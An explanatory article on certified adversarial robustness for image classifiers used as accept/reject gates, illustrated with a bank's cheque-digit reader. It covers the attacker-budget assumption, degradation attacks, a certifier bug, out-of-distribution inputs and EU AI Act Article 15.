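In the theorem by Mangal and colleagues, an attacker alters an original picture x and submits the result, x′, which is at most r away from x. The gate receives only x′. If it certifies x′ at radius r, the network gives every picture within r of x′ the same label as x′. Distance is symmetric, so x is one of those pictures, and the alteration has not changed the network's label.

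Mangal and colleagues conclude that an accepted input "is not an adversarial example", meaning only that the attack has not changed the network's label. Someone may still have altered the image, and the network may also have misclassified the original.

Cullen and colleagues do not assume any limit on the attacker's changes. A certificate is a lower limit on the distance from an input x′ to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If the network has classified x′ correctly, an adversarial example may lie just beyond that distance. If x′ is itself an adversarial example, any input that gets the correct label is at least that far away. The certified radius can be the same in both cases, and only someone who knows the true label can tell them apart.

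Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker's limit is known and the certificate covers it, but they doubt that a company using certificates to accept or reject inputs will know that limit.

### Along a line

Suppose the original digit lies 0.8 from the nearest boundary between two labels, with no other boundaries nearby. The gate's radius is 0.5, and the certifier is complete, so it certifies every input that is robust at that radius. The attacker moves straight towards the boundary and past it.

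| Attacker moves | Distance from boundary afterwards | Network's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | correct | accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | correct | rejected |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | wrong | rejected |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | wrong | accepted |

The gate's guarantee holds only if an attacker can change an input by at most 0.5. Within that limit, the attacker can cause a rejection but not a wrong answer. A change of 1.5 can produce a wrong answer with a valid certificate, as happened in *Breaking certified defenses*.

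The same reasoning works for any original that the network reads correctly. If the original lies at a distance b from the nearest boundary, the attacker needs a change of more than

> b − r to force a rejection, and at least b + r to get a wrong answer accepted.

If a correctly classified picture is a distance b from the decision boundary, moving it a distance a straight towards the boundary leaves b − a. The gate rejects pictures less than r from the boundary, so it rejects this one when a is greater than b − r. For the gate to accept a wrong answer, the picture must move at least b + r. This is because every picture closer than b to the original has the correct label, and every picture within r of a wrongly accepted one has the wrong label, so the two sets can't overlap.

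Without the gate, the attacker in the example gets a wrong answer by moving the input just over 0.8. The gate raises that distance to 1.3, but a change of just over 0.3 is now enough to stop the system from answering. A gate with a radius of 0.7 would move the two thresholds to 1.5 and 0.1. A larger radius therefore makes it harder to force a wrong answer but easier to force a rejection.

### Twice the radius

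For the system to keep answering under every attack of up to r, b − r must be at least r. The network must therefore be robust at the original to twice the gate's radius:

> b ≥ 2r.

In the example, b would have to be at least 1.0 instead of 0.8. If a picture with a different label lies closer than 2r to the original, the attacker can submit the picture halfway between them. That picture is within r of both, and they have different labels, so no sound certifier can certify it.

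With an incomplete certifier, even if a picture is robust to 2r, the pictures within r of it may not all get a certificate for r, because the certifier can fail on a robust input. In Lipschitz-bounded networks, moving a picture by some distance lowers its certified radius by at most that distance, so if the original has a certificate for 2r, any picture within r of it has one for r. The smoothing formula has the same property, apart from sampling error.

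Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, used the factor of two to work out how much a system gains from being allowed to reject inputs. If a classifier is robust to r and has a gate at r, it either rejects or answers correctly under attacks of up to 2r. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a detector that handles attacks of up to 2r can be turned into a classifier that answers correctly under attacks of up to r. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within r for one that the detector accepts and uses that input's label. The search is far too slow for real use, but the proof lets readers compare detection claims directly with classification claims.

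Suppose a supplier claims 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, with rejection allowed. This implies that a slow classifier could reach 90% at 4/255 without rejecting anything. The best known classifier reached about 79% when Tramèr wrote. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors completely. But results for certified detectors agreed closely with the theory. A buyer can apply the same test by halving the radius in a supplier's detection claim and comparing the claimed accuracy with the best classifier results at that smaller radius.

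Ordinary accuracy also falls, because the system answers only where the network is robust. With a complete certifier, the share of unaltered inputs that the system answers correctly equals the network's robust accuracy.

### Building the gate

Adding a certifier to a trained network usually makes it too slow or makes it reject too many inputs, so *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead builds the gate into a Lipschitz-bounded network, which abstains near its decision boundaries. Accepted inputs with different labels are then at least a set distance apart. In the line example, this gap is between 0.3 and 1.3.

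The code that accepts or rejects inputs needs as much care as the network. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found a mistake in an earlier certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. It certified any input whose labels all had equal scores, at every radius they tried. The correct radius is zero, because no label scores higher than the others. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone with access to the network's weights could find such inputs for models that classify handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

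An ordinary test set would probably contain no exact ties, so the mistake could go unnoticed until someone exploited it. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the program is correct.

### Forcing rejections

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can force rejections at every gate based on local robustness, even with a complete certifier. Such a gate rejects some inputs that have the same label as every genuine input within r. In the line example, the digit that has moved by 0.5 still has the correct label, but the gate rejects it because of pictures beyond the boundary, though possibly no genuine cheque looks like them. The paper demonstrates such attacks on the best certified defences of the time.

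The certified accuracies of LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded network described earlier, give an idea of how much damage an attacker could do. Its largest version for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies and certifies 81.7% of test pictures at an l2 radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. A gate at 36/255 would therefore answer 81.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker who altered every picture within a budget of 36/255 could make the gate reject some of these, but would lower that share by at most 13.1 percentage points, to 68.6%.

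Developers seldom report this second figure, though they can measure it with their existing method by testing at twice the gate's radius. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) calls for guarantees of this kind, which limit how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. The paper is mainly about attackers who tamper with training so that certification fails later, and a certificate for altered inputs does not cover such attacks.

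Developers also need to count abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified robustness to protect private information, counts every query without a valid certificate as an abstention, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. In its attack tests, the model must always return a label. Otherwise an attack could fail just because the model abstained, which happens more often on hard tasks. A low error rate is impressive only if the rejection rate is also low, since a gate can avoid all errors by rejecting every input.

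### The clerk's workload

Every digit on a cheque needs its own certificate. If the gate accepts 95% of digits and its failures are independent, 23% of cheques with five-digit amounts will go to a clerk. An attacker can send a cheque to the clerk by spoiling just one digit.

The clerk is a good fallback because faint noise that confuses a network doesn't stop a person from reading a 1. But an attacker can send altered pictures faster than the clerk can read them, which could delay everyone else's payments. The bank can limit how many rejected cheques each account may submit in a day. It should also decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. If the system then starts accepting uncertified digits, an attacker could fill the queue to get altered cheques accepted.

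Not every application has a good fallback for rejected inputs. A person can't review a rejected camera frame before a moving car has to act, and stopping suddenly at every rejection would be dangerous. A malware analyst can review a rejected file, but the review may take hours.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. A missing certificate is a good reason to send an input to a person, but weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the gate rejects all attacks and 15% of ordinary cheques, and one cheque in 1,000 is an attack. Then only about one rejection in 150 is an attack. A sudden rise in rejections from one account would be a much better warning sign.

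### Where the attacker's limit comes from

The gate's guarantee depends on a limit that the gate can't check, because it never receives the original. The bank therefore has to justify the limit some other way.

The usual justification for a small radius, that people would notice a larger change, is weak for an automatic gate because nobody looks at the inputs it accepts. Even a photograph covered in obvious noise could receive a certificate and be accepted. The bank could have clerks inspect a random sample of accepted cheques, but this would catch only some of the altered ones.

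Physical limits are more convincing. If the camera is in a locked machine at the branch, the bank can measure how much dirt, glare and sensor noise change the picture, and set the radius accordingly. An attacker can still alter the cheque itself, so the limit must also allow for changes in ink. No such limit applies when the customer sends a file, because the customer can change every pixel by any amount.

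Whatever limit it assumes, the bank should keep its certificates private, as Cullen and colleagues advise, because they can help an attacker.

### Wrong and unfamiliar inputs

A certificate can be evidence that a label is right, though it does not prove it. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, trained four small networks to recognise ten kinds of German traffic sign. They certified each test picture for the label the network gave it, right or wrong. Requiring at least a small certified radius removed about 75% of the misclassified pictures but only about 11% of the correctly classified ones.

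In their example, right answers fell from about 90% of all pictures to 80%, and wrong answers from 8% to 2%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 8% to 2.4%. That is a useful gain on pictures that no attacker has altered. It does not contradict Cullen and colleagues, who acknowledge that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates but point out that no theory guarantees it. Without that guarantee, an attacker can look for exceptions.

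The relation also weakened when the pictures changed. On unaltered pictures, a correctly classified sign had a larger certified radius than a misclassified one 87.7% of the time in the best network. Rotating the pictures by up to 30 degrees reduced this to 77.2%. Rescaling them by factors between 0.1 and 1 reduced it to 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Rescaling also cut accuracy to 38.6%, so the certified radius was least useful for detecting mistakes when they were most common.

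Inputs that belong to none of the classes are a different problem. Franco and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of many linear pieces, almost any input multiplied by a large enough number ends up in a region where one label leads by a growing margin. The certified radius then grows with the distance from the training data. They acknowledge that real images can't be arbitrarily far from that data, because pixel values are limited.

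Their experiments gave mixed results. The table shows how often a familiar test picture ranked above an unfamiliar one when pictures were ranked by certified radius or by the network's confidence in its top label. Random ranking would score 50%.

| Network | Unfamiliar pictures | By certified radius | By confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained with random noise | Japanese characters | 90.2% | 87.4% |
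| Traffic signs, trained on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Traffic signs, trained to notice unfamiliar pictures | CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.9% | 97.9% |

In the last row, everyday photographs usually had larger certified radii than traffic signs. Training the network to detect unfamiliar pictures made its confidence an excellent indicator of them, but its certificates were misleading for this purpose. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs alongside the certifier. The bank would need one too, since the certifier could certify a stray signature in the amount box as a 3. These networks had at most a few thousand units, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on much larger ones.

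### Security theatre

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A manager who hears that a model has a guarantee against adversarial examples may decide that it needs no other protection. The researchers compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what published data can reveal about individuals, where companies have an incentive to advertise their formal guarantees.

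They also consider the reply that any improvement in security, even an incomplete one, is worth having. They accept this in principle but expect the word "guarantee" to make companies complacent and draw attention away from other defences. They reject the excuse that certificates are only for technical users at this stage, because those users still have to explain the limits to colleagues who make decisions.

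The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues offer no measurements to support it. They call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. The reply is also too simple, because although a gate makes wrong answers harder to obtain, it sends honest customers' cheques to clerks and gives attackers an easier way to disrupt the service. Whether the bank gains overall depends on how much a misread cheque costs compared with a delayed one.

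A supplier could prevent much of the misunderstanding by stating the radius, the kinds of change covered and the rejection rate whenever it mentions the guarantee. The bank should also keep the checks it would want without the gate, such as holding large payments until the cheque clears.

### What the law asks for

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act makes some of its ethical principles binding on high-risk systems. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must also state the levels of accuracy and how they measured them.

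Article 15(5) names adversarial examples. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use them. The same requirement covers tampering with training data or ready-made components, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

This wording does not require a robustness certificate, and a certificate alone could not satisfy it. A gate can prevent wrong answers caused by small changes to the input, and a clerk can respond to the inputs it rejects. But a certificate can't detect whether an attack has taken place, and it doesn't address tampered training data or stolen information. A provider would also have to explain why the certified radius is appropriate to the risk, which again requires justifying the limit assumed for the attacker.

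Certificates could still be part of the evidence. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an unofficial guide from a German research institute, suggests that providers document accuracy, error rates and limits, and keep reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could include certified accuracy and rejection rates in those reports. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make it clearer what counts as enough.

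ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so it is more directly relevant to certificates than Article 15 is. But following it does not by itself establish that the result is good enough for a particular product, or that the product complies with the Act.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products. The high-risk category probably includes a system that decides who gets a loan but not a cheque reader.

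The bank's plan for uncertified digits is sensible if it can staff the queue during an attack. But a customer who controls the file could alter it by more than the gate's radius, so the bank should not treat a certificate as proof that the amount is genuine.
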